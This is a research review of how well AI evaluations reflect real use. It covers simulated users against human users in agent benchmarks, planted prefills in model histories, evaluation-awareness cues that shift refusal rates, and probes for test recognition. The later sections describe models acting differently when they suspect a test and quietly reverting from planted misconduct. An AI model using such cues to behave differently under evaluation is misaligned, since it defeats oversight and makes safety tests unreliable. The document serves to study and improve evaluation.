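Bae could choose which pairs to examine because NVIDIA had documented its assumptions. Riasat recommends comparing covariances, which covers every pair at once. For two yes-or-no features, the covariance is the share of cases with both, minus the product of the two separate shares. Suppose that roughly 44% of workers are women and 12% operate machines. If the two were unrelated, 5.3% of workers would be female machine operators. The figure is 1.2% using the official share of women among operators and 3.5% using the personas'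 share. The covariances are therefore about −4.1 and −1.8 percentage points, so comparing them shows the difference even though the totals for women and for operators match.

For each data set, Riasat puts the covariances of all pairs of features in a matrix, then subtracts one matrix from the other and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Since the result depends on each feature's units, Riasat also reports a version with correlations, which always lie between −1 and 1. For two yes-or-no features, the size of the correlation equals Cramér's V, and its sign shows the direction of the association, which V does not.

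This check would detect all three failures Bae found if each occupation, field of study and age band had its own yes-or-no feature. Riasat proves that a small covariance difference keeps certain standard analyses stable, such as fitting a straight line to two quantities. No such guarantee exists for a language model's behavior, so a developer would still have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

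The check would miss an interaction among three features. Suppose that men and women are equally numerous and that half of each group studied engineering. In the real population, 30% of men who studied engineering and women who studied other fields become managers, but only 10% of everyone else does. The rate is then 20% for men, for women, for people who studied engineering and for people who didn't. A generator without interactions would make managers of 20% of each of the four groups. Every covariance would match, but the synthetic set would have twice as many female managers who studied engineering as it should.

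NVIDIA says it left out this kind of dependence. Bae compared occupation with sex and with field of study separately, so the size of the missing interaction is still unknown. Measuring it would require official figures that break occupations down by sex and field of study together.

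## Simulated users compared with real people

A language model playing a persona with the right age, sex and job may still not write or react like such a person. Several research groups have compared simulated users with real ones on the same tasks, and some also measured how well an AI agent did with each. These comparisons can help show whether the simulators that most resemble people also give the most accurate test results.

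### Simulators that match people on some features only

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations cover 16 subjects, such as job applications, nutrition and songwriting, and each contains at least four user turns on a single task. One simulator, UserLM, is a model trained on real users' messages. The other six use GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, each told in one version to play "a human user" and in the other to play a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

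The last two columns below give total variation distances from real users, in percentage points, for the emotions that users express and the personal information they reveal.

| | User turns | Words per conversation | Distance on emotion | Distance on personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.01 | 150 | | |
| GPT-5.2, task persona | 7.01 | 2,102 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.03 | 659 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
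| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.01 | 418 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.32 | 309 | 11.9 | 57.9 |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 3.0 | 22.7 |

GPT-5.2 with a task persona matches the real number of turns exactly but writes 14 times as many words. Of the seven simulators, it is the closest to real people on emotion and the furthest off on personal information. A developer could therefore rank it first or last, depending on which of these statistics they checked.

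The match in average turns is also weaker than it looks. Every simulator had to continue for at least four turns and stop after ten, so no average could be more than three turns from 7. GPT-5.2's distribution of conversation lengths fits less well than its average, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.23 turns from the real distribution. GPT-4o-mini with a task persona has a lower average, 6.34 turns, but a distance of only 0.70. Across the 16 subjects, GPT-5.2's average number of turns has a correlation of −0.28 with the real average. With so few subjects that could be chance, but it provides no evidence that GPT-5.2 talks longer about the subjects that people talk longer about.

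UserLM comes closest to real users on most of the measures, but it had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations. It still misses some combinations. For instance, people express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM does not reproduce this difference.

The prompted simulators praise the chatbot more than real users do and tell it more about themselves, and most make fewer writing errors. These differences should make the simulators easier for a chatbot to handle and its test results too optimistic. But the comparison did not measure how well the chatbot did with either kind of user, so it can't confirm either effect.

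### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, makes it possible to measure success with both. A language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop and follows written instructions, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with different switches. The agent has to deal with the request using its tools while obeying company policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state.

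In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in the United States. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in its success comes from the user or from chance.

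GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and reached 77.8% with the most favorable ones. A developer who relied on one of those simulators would expect the agent to fail about 22% of the time, but it fails about 36% of the time with people.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, a human participant typed only those, and the task took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person kept repeating that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

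The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators that were fine-tuned to play users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models have trouble following complicated instructions, not because they are more realistic. A simulator can therefore lower an inflated success rate just by playing the user badly.

The human results also have weaknesses. The participants were playing a role and did not care whether the air purifier was returned. A model also rejected some of their conversations for careless role-play, which may have left a more diligent group than ordinary customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only once it has what it came for, so it can never decide to drop its request. The participants also had instructions to complete every request, so customers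 who give up or change their minds are largely missing from both the simulated and the human data.

### Feature scores, calibration error and the combined index

To measure resemblance, Zhou and colleagues sorted their features into four groups:

- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, meaning how much detail the user gives and how early
- clarification, such as questions and expressions of doubt
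- error reaction, which covers emotional words, accusations and changes of plan

The score for each feature is twice the smaller of two averages, one for people and one for the simulator, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. Equal averages score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the politeness score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The score for a group of features is the mean of their scores.

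These scores compare averages, so they cover less than the marginals and don't measure combinations. This matters most for error reaction, which a program scored by searching all of a user's messages for expressions such as "frustrated", "unacceptable" or "on second thought", without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A simulator that complained as often as people do, but at random moments, would get a perfect score.

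The outcome calibration error measures how closely the agent's success rate with a simulator matches its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues divided the tasks into five difficulty levels by the agent's average success across all the simulators. At each level they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with one simulator and with people, then averaged the five differences, weighted by the number of tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 10 percentage points more often with the simulator than with people on the easier half of the tasks, and 10 points less often on the harder half. Its overall success rate is the same with both, but the calibration error is 0.10. Chance alone produces some error, and when the researchers compared the groups of people with one another, the error was 0.081.

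The overall index runs from 0 to 100 and is the mean of six numbers. Four are the feature scores, and the fifth is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The sixth measures how closely a model's questionnaire ratings of the agent agree with people's. People score 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

### Feature match and outcome match

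| Simulator | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 0.117 | 71.1 |
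| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Simulators that score higher for resemblance to real users on a given feature do not always produce more accurate test results. Among the 16 simulators in the study's main comparison, GPT-4o has the fourth-lowest score for style but the lowest calibration error, 0.096. GPT-5.1 has the highest score for error reaction but a much larger calibration error, 0.172.

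The appendix, which covers all 31, has more striking cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts the agent's success with people as well as one group of people predicts it for another, but its index is the fourth-lowest. GPT-3.5-turbo has a higher index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet despite having by far the worst calibration error, because calibration makes up only a sixth of the index. Going from the best calibration error to the worst changes the index by 4.3 points, while going from the best style score to the worst changes it by 6.5.

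Ranking all 31 simulators by the average of their four published feature scores gives an order only weakly related to their ranking by published calibration error. The rank correlation is about 0.13, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. Without the four fine-tuned models, it is about zero.

There may still be a modest relationship that these numbers are too noisy to show. A simulator's calibration error typically varies by 0.02 or 0.03 depending on which group of people it is compared with, and many of the simulators differ from each other by less than that. Features other than word counts might also work better. But choosing a simulator by these feature scores would have worked little better than choosing at random.

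*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with other measures. It compares simulators by success rate and by whether the same kinds of failure occur as with real users, and finds that different measures favor different simulators. When a Llama model played the user, the simplest baseline came closest to the human success rate of 61%.

In the τ-bench study, participants often disagreed with the automatic check about whether a conversation had succeeded. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successes, and about a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. The association between the two verdicts was weak (Cramér's V = 0.168). A simulator with a low calibration error therefore predicts the results of the automatic check, but not necessarily customer satisfaction.

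### Two groups of people with similar messages and different results

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a separate human study on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They recruited about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in another. Six of the nine groups were in the United States, divided by age and by whether participants mostly spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. The other three were in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

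| | Simulated user | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 16.2 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Words per user message | 13.4 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| User messages with a question | 18.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Polite user messages | 39.2% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Agent's success rate | 50.0% | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The simulated user, also GPT-4o, is close to people on turns and words but asks more questions and is twice as polite. The two groups of people are nearly the same on every feature in the table, much closer than any simulator is likely to get, yet the agent succeeded 11 percentage points less often with one of them. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A developer who used one group to stand in for the other would not have found a problem by checking these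 features.

The features evidently leave out whatever caused the difference. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%), which suggests that it misunderstood them more often. Such misunderstanding would not show up in the length or politeness of a message.

The agent's overall success rate with the simulated user is almost exactly its rate with Standard American English speakers, but its rates on particular groups of tasks differ in both directions. For American participants as a whole, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of this difference is probably due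 to chance, because Seshadri and colleagues classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, and another five runs with the same simulator would probably have included some successes. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by averaging over 31 simulators to decide which tasks were difficult.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people, and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones. With people, the more common cause was a user who misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A developer who studied the simulated failures would spend time correcting the agent's execution, but real customers needed an agent that noticed their mistakes.

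Results also depended on which model played the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators could easily mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

### Prompts that tried to correct the differences

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users behave more like people by changing the simulator's prompt. In a test on 50 of their tasks, they used the study's findings to instruct GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

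| Feature | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
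| Messages that change plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The first three features moved closer to human levels, and the other four moved further away. Uncertainty rose from about the human rate to twice that rate. Emotional words matched the human rate exactly under the default prompt but became rarer under the new one, even though it called for frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

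This experiment is small. Its 50 tasks are spread over five levels of difficulty, on average ten per level, so different outcomes on a few tasks would change the result considerably. The choice of tasks also matters. With the default prompt, the same simulator had a calibration error of 0.102 on all 165 tasks and 0.18 on these 50. Most of the fall in the index comes from the error-reaction score, which depends on words that even people rarely use. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that closing the gap with a prompt is not straightforward.

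Seshadri and colleagues tried a simpler change, telling the simulated user to be polite at most once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya, although the conversations showed no obvious national traits.

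A prompt can't adjust one feature without changing others, and the correct setting for one group of users may be wrong for another. These difficulties are more basic than Goodhart's law, which doesn't explain the results because nobody in these experiments was tuning a prompt to pass a check.

### Testing simulators with a good and a bad assistant

Developers usually want to test a new agent that users have not yet tried. A simulator might copy how people talked to the old agent but react to the new one in ways that no person would. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google designed a check for this in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About 80% of the shopping tasks went to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a degraded search.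 The participants did not know that there were two assistants. After each task, they reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration 16% of the time with the bad assistant and 6% with the good one.

Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators, all built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which included advice to quit if it became too annoyed. The second was also given the three most similar human conversations before writing each message. They trained the third on the human conversations.

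Meshi and colleagues first compared the distributions of features such as length, words per turn and how often the user rejects a recommendation. The two simulators that used human data came much closer to people than the prompted one did, and their charts look similar to the human ones, but statistical tests still found differences on most features. The same tests found no differences between two groups of the human participants, so ordinary variation between people does not account for the gap.

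The second test uses a discriminator to tell simulated conversations from human ones. With only a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right 57% of the time, little better than guessing. After training on examples, it was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human. A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time, though differences in word choice may not affect the assistant.

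When a discriminator fails to detect simulated users, how much that proves depends heavily on its training. Meshi and colleagues trained another discriminator with only the prompted simulator's conversations as synthetic examples, and it classified 96% of the trained simulator's conversations as human. This is a reason for caution about *PersonaForge* (2026), in which human judges read 64 transcripts and could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones (51.6% accuracy). PersonaForge's simulator may well be better than Google's, but a trained discriminator would be a harder test than human judges.

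The third test, which Meshi and colleagues call counterfactual validation, comes closer to what a developer needs to know. They gave the simulators human data from the good assistant only, then had them talk to the bad one. Both simulators with human data became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The prompted simulator stayed patient and polite. Switching from the bad assistant's data to the good assistant also worked.

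This is good evidence that a simulator can learn both how people write and how they react. The discriminator test was an incomplete measure, because all three simulators failed it about equally badly, even though two reacted realistically and one did not.

Unlike the error-reaction score in the τ-bench study, the test links the user's behavior to what the assistant did. But it covers only one kind of bad assistant, and a repetitive or long-winded one might provoke different reactions. A language model also judged how frustrated the simulated users were. Its ratings of real participants agreed only weakly with the participants' own reports, though human observers did no better. Meshi and colleagues did not check whether the more realistic simulators measure an assistant's quality more accurately. In a shorter account, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) say it is an open question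 how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

### Where simulated users agree with people

Some simulators measure quality reasonably well. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine AI assistants to solve a math problem or write a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and, separately, rate the assistant. They compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, one for each assistant at each math difficulty level or with each document type.

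With an ordinary prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for math and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a profile of a real user, based on that person's conversation. A profile might include details such as writing short messages, rarely asking for examples or preferring a formal tone. A simulated conversation cost less than 3% as much as a human one.

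Comparing the profiles also gives some indication of which features matter. For math, a profile of how the user interacts, such as how thoroughly they answer and how often they ask for help, produced the correlation of 0.77. A profile of how the user writes, including grammar and spelling, produced 0.62, hardly better than no profile. Dou and colleagues suggest that current models handle variations in surface style well. If so, many of the differences that discriminators detect have little effect on the assistant.

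Dou and colleagues note that simulators that more closely resembled people did not always agree better with human ratings. In the math task, the simulator that a judge found hardest to tell from a person had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, and the simulator with the highest correlation was easier to detect. In the document task, the correlation was 0.64 for the least detectable simulator and 0.70 for one that the judge could identify about 80% of the time.

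How closely simulated users match real people depends on what is being predicted. For single conversations the correlations were below 0.4, so a simulated user poorly predicts how a particular person will fare. For ranking the nine assistants, the profile-based simulators reached a correlation of 0.88 in math but only 0.37 in documents. The documents figure is weak evidence against the simulators, because people rated seven of the nine document assistants within 0.4 points of one another, which left little difference to rank.

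Each profile comes from a conversation with the assistant whose rating the simulator is meant to predict, which may be another problem. If that assistant was poor, the profile may describe an irritable user, and the simulator will then be irritable too. Some of the agreement between simulated and real users could therefore come from the profile rather than from a realistic reaction to the assistant.

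In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulators, including this problem. Other faults made simulated users approve broken work, forget their requirements, switch language, or favor one agent over the rest. The researchers then ran checks adapted from four earlier studies to see which faults lowered a simulator's score. The checks from SimulatorArena caught six of the ten, and those from the τ-bench study caught none. All four sets of checks missed the favoritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranking.

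A new set of checks by the same researchers detected all ten faults, though they had designed it with the gaps in the older checks in mind. They used it to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions, in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and games. The simulator from SimulatorArena ranked the agents most accurately, but by these more careful measures a different one was closest to real users, both as a population and individually.

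Simulators may be better suited to ranking agents than to estimating how often an agent will fail. If a simulator inflates every agent's success rate by 10 points, the ranking is still correct even though the rates are wrong. But the ranking can change if the simulator helps some agents more than others, for example by volunteering details that a weaker agent would have forgotten to ask for.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Developers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold for the human results, and should use separate human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. Agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but the simulators may share faults.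 Most of the general-purpose models in the τ-bench study erred in the same direction, so averaging their results would still have made the agent look better than it was.

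## Planted histories and other cues that models react to

Researchers can find out which features a model responds to by changing only one thing in a conversation and seeing whether the model behaves differently. They have done this by planting prefills in the model's history and by adding cues that suggest the model is being tested, such as a notice that a grader will read the answer. They found several features that ordinary realism checks ignore, but also evidence that many of these features make little difference to behavior.

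### Planting a preference the model doesn't hold

Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell its own earlier text from text that someone inserted or edited in its name. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues measured it with everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee. They avoided harmful material because a model may refuse to continue a harmful history because of the harm, without noticing that someone else wrote it. They asked each model 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept only those on which it chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

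The researchers then planted text that argued for the other option. For instance, if a model preferred indie games to blockbusters, the text praised blockbusters. They put the text in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for one final answer. The planted reasoning and opening words broke off mid-sentence, so the model had to continue from there.

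A judge model decided whether the final answer moved away from the planted position, which counted as reverting. The researchers also asked the tested model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer without reasoning. Few models both accept prefills and have enough stable preferences, so the experiment covers only eight: three Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

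Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the opposing text in its reasoning but only 9% of the opposing earlier turns. It never flagged text it had written itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. With the most favorable prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of planted reasoning, but it was less accurate when the question didn't mention tampering. In another experiment, 14 models received conversations in which the researchers had replaced some of the assistant's turns. Several could identify the replacements well above chance when asked, but they almost never remarked on the changes when they only had to continue the conversation. A tester who searched transcripts for such remarks would badly underestimate the models' ability to detect replaced turns.

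### Reverting without flagging anything

When a prefill opposed its usual preference, Opus 4.5 often returned to that preference without reporting that anything was wrong. The table gives the share of opposing prefills in which this happened.

| Place of the planted text | Reverted but did not flag it | Flagged it but did not revert |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Opening words of the answer | 12% | 28% |
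| Earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

Across all eight models and all three places, the correlation between accuracy at detecting planted text and the rate of reverting was only 0.08.

Questioning the model afterwards and discarding every conversation it flags would do little to solve the problem. With planted earlier turns, this would remove 9 conversations in 100. Opus 4.5 reverted in about 33 of the 100, and 28 of those would remain among the 91 kept, so the rate of reverting would fall from 33% to 31%.

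Reverting matters most in misalignment-continuation tests. If the model returns to good conduct because the planted misconduct doesn't match how it usually behaves, the tester records a pass, but the same model might have continued if it had reached that point by itself. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about histories of this kind, it denied having written 88% of them. They had no comparable histories that it had written, so they could not estimate how many of its own it would also have denied.

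A model may also revert simply because its preference is firm. One that prefers indie games might return to that preference even after praising blockbusters unprompted, in which case the planted text would be a fair substitute for a real lapse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the model recognizing the planted text without reporting it. Telling them apart would require cases in which the model argued against its own preference unprompted, but the researchers had selected questions on which it almost never does.

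### Wording affects detection, and preference affects reverting

To separate the effects of style and content, the researchers had four other models rephrase the planted text without changing its position. For Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7, enough to raise a detection rate of 9% to around 30%. The odds rose even more for the other two Claude models. But rephrasing had essentially no effect on how often models reverted.

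Models were more likely to revert when the text opposed their preference, with the odds rising by a factor of 6.5 to 32, depending on the model. Much of that effect is built into the measure, since "reverting" from text that supports a model's preference would mean abandoning a choice it had made seven times out of seven. Rewording changed one of the two responses a lot and the other hardly at all, which is stronger evidence that they have different causes.

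The important cue varies by model, even for detection alone. Gemini 3 Flash detected rephrased text no more often than the original, but opposition to its preference multiplied its odds of detection by 3.7. Opposition multiplied Opus 4.5's odds by only 1.7.

Some cues were accidents of the test setup. Developers of closed models don't let outsiders write in the model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers planted a visible tag that opens a block of reasoning. When they asked Opus 4.5 to explain how it had detected planted reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned the odd structure, chiefly this tag. A model's explanation may not give the real cause, but the tag is a plausible one because Opus 4.5 rarely writes it in reply to a casual question. The 35% figure may therefore reflect the workaround more than the planted argument.

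A similar accident happened with long coding transcripts. Inspect, the researchers' testing software, added tags to messages from GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages were not its own, and removing them substantially changed how often it said so. The tags appeared only in the raw data sent to the model, so someone reading the conversation on a screen would not have seen them.

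### Why a check on length, topic or tone would miss this

The rephrased earlier turns are almost a direct test of such a check. The instructions for rephrasing them required the same position, arguments and conversational tone, and a length within 20% of the original. A tester who compared length, topic and tone would find the two versions interchangeable, although one is much easier for a Claude model to detect. A discriminator trained on the wording might distinguish the two versions, but its accuracy would not show that wording affects detection without affecting reverting.

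Whether a planted turn matches the model's preferences is even harder to check, because the answer depends on the model as well as the text. A paragraph praising blockbuster games fits the history of a model that prefers them, but not that of a model that prefers indie games. Comparing synthetic conversations with real ones can't reveal this mismatch, however many features the tester includes. The tester would have to compare the planted turn with what the model under test would have written in its place.

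Real conversations can have the same problem. In Anthropic's tests that continue older models' conversations, every message is genuine, but the new model did not write the earlier replies. Rewriting those replies in the new model's style should make them harder to detect, since explicit detection fell when Wang and colleagues generated planted text from examples of a model's own answers. But style hardly affects reverting, so the rewriting probably wouldn't prevent it.

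### Eight cues that suggest a test

Cues in users' messages, tool results and instructions can also lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. *Decomposing and Measuring Evaluation Awareness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that varies eight such cues independently to separate their effects. No cue worked on every model, and combinations of cues amplified awareness. A synthetic set could therefore contain each cue as often as real use does and still look more like a test if the cues occurred together more often.

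The benchmark also separates how recognizable a test is from how readily a model acts on recognizing it. Recognition rarely changed what the models did, which counts against the objection that testers may have matched the wrong features. A difference that a model notices but doesn't act on doesn't affect the test's results, so testers may need to match only a few features, even if models can notice far too many to list.

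A larger comparison of models found similar results, with some serious exceptions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, first plain and then with four framings. In 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing, the model's compliance rate changed by a statistically significant amount. With 200 requests per combination, a shift of a few percentage points could easily go undetected, so the other 119 results mainly rule out large effects.

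Telling models that the situation was hypothetical hardly changed average compliance, but it raised Qwen2-7B's by 30 percentage points. Telling them that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. These two statements imply opposite things about whether the model is being tested, yet they had nearly the same effect. Perhaps any sign that the answer had consequences made the models more careful, in which case belief in a test was not the cause.

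Nayan and colleagues also found that the better models were at telling test transcripts from real ones, the less the framings affected them (rank correlation −0.79). The relationship remained after they adjusted for model size. This gives some reassurance that better recognition need not distort results more, at least among the open models they tested, most of which were small.

The number of significant effects also depended on how the researchers judged whether a response complied. They found 21 when they used a language model but only one when they used keywords, so a tester using keywords would have concluded that framing made almost no difference.

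### Labels and notices in 32,000 runs

Labels that separate evaluation prompts from real ones can predict how often a model will refuse. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a single-author draft, reports 32,170 runs in several experiments. One experiment used 200 prompts from a collection released by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Half of the prompts were labeled as written for an evaluation, and half came from ordinary use.

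All six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points, and five of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With a neutral instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 18% of the evaluation prompts and 2% of the others.

This doesn't show that the models recognized a test. People who write evaluations include requests that a model should refuse, so a model that couldn't recognize a test would also refuse more of them. Jonnalagadda accepts that the label may stand for the topic, format or harmfulness of a prompt. Still, the finding suggests that refusal rates on evaluation prompts may be a poor estimate of how often a model refuses ordinary users.

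A separate experiment changed the instructions while keeping the prompts fixed. A notice to the model stated that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review its response and compare it with deployment behavior. On prompts written to test alignment, the full notice lowered Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 points and raised Qwen3's by 5.4 points. It had no detectable effect on the other four models.

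Jonnalagadda then tested each clause alone. None of the 18 combinations of clause and model had a significant effect after correction, so a tester who examined the clauses one at a time would have detected no effect. For Opus 4.7, the three separate estimates add up to −7.7 points, close to the −6.7 for the whole notice. This is consistent with each clause contributing a little, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it. The combined effect could differ from the sum by up to 7 points in one direction or 5 in the other, about as much as the effect itself.

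The evidence supports the directions of these effects better than their sizes. In an earlier run with 75 safety prompts, the notice cut Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 34 percentage points on the 65 prompts where its reasoning never clearly mentioned evaluation. But in another run with 125 safety prompts from the same source, the notice didn't change its refusal rate. Jonnalagadda attributes the contrast partly to averaging over other kinds of task, but that can't explain it because the second result covers only safety prompts.

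Jonnalagadda also tested whether written remarks about evaluation explain the changes in refusals. The notice raised the share of runs in which Qwen3 made such remarks from 7% to 45%. At first, refusals seemed to rise 22 points more on safety prompts where the notice led to a new remark than on those where it did not. When Jonnalagadda repeated the analysis on new prompts, following a plan registered in advance, the difference was −1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points.

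That agrees with work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, which Jonnalagadda summarizes. They inserted or deleted remarks about evaluation in the reasoning of eight open models and found little effect on the answers. The answers also differed by at most 3.7 points between runs where the models made such remarks spontaneously and runs where they didn't. But refusals and answers to survey-like questions may be less sensitive than other behavior. Schoen and colleagues, whom Jonnalagadda also cites, found that similar edits changed how often models acted covertly.

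### What probes can add to a list of features

All these experiments depend on someone thinking of a cue to vary. A white-box method, which examines the model's internal activity and not just its output, might reveal features that nobody thought of. The simplest such method is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's internal activity as lists of numbers while it processes test prompts and real prompts, subtract the average for one group from the average for the other, and score a new prompt by how far its numbers lie in the resulting direction.

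*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes in this way and compared them with simple rules based on prompt length or special symbols. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the probes could separate real-world test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B, and that they classified existing deception tests as test-like. A developer could use the probes' scores to find the synthetic conversations that most need rewriting, without first identifying what makes them look artificial.

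However, a probe may only have learned what benchmarks look like. Benchmarks tend to use fixed layouts, such as multiple-choice options, while real users write freely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested probes on evaluation and deployment requests, each written in both styles. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout and did not carry over to free-form prompts. The training examples may be the problem, since Nayan and colleagues report that the same study recovered a real signal by training on pairs that separate format from context.

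A probe's score also doesn't reliably predict what a model writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models. Each could separate evaluation prompts from real ones at its best layer, but the correlation between a prompt's score and the model's remarks about being tested never exceeded 0.19, roughly what random directions produced. At least 94% of responses had no such remarks, so there was little for the scores to predict.

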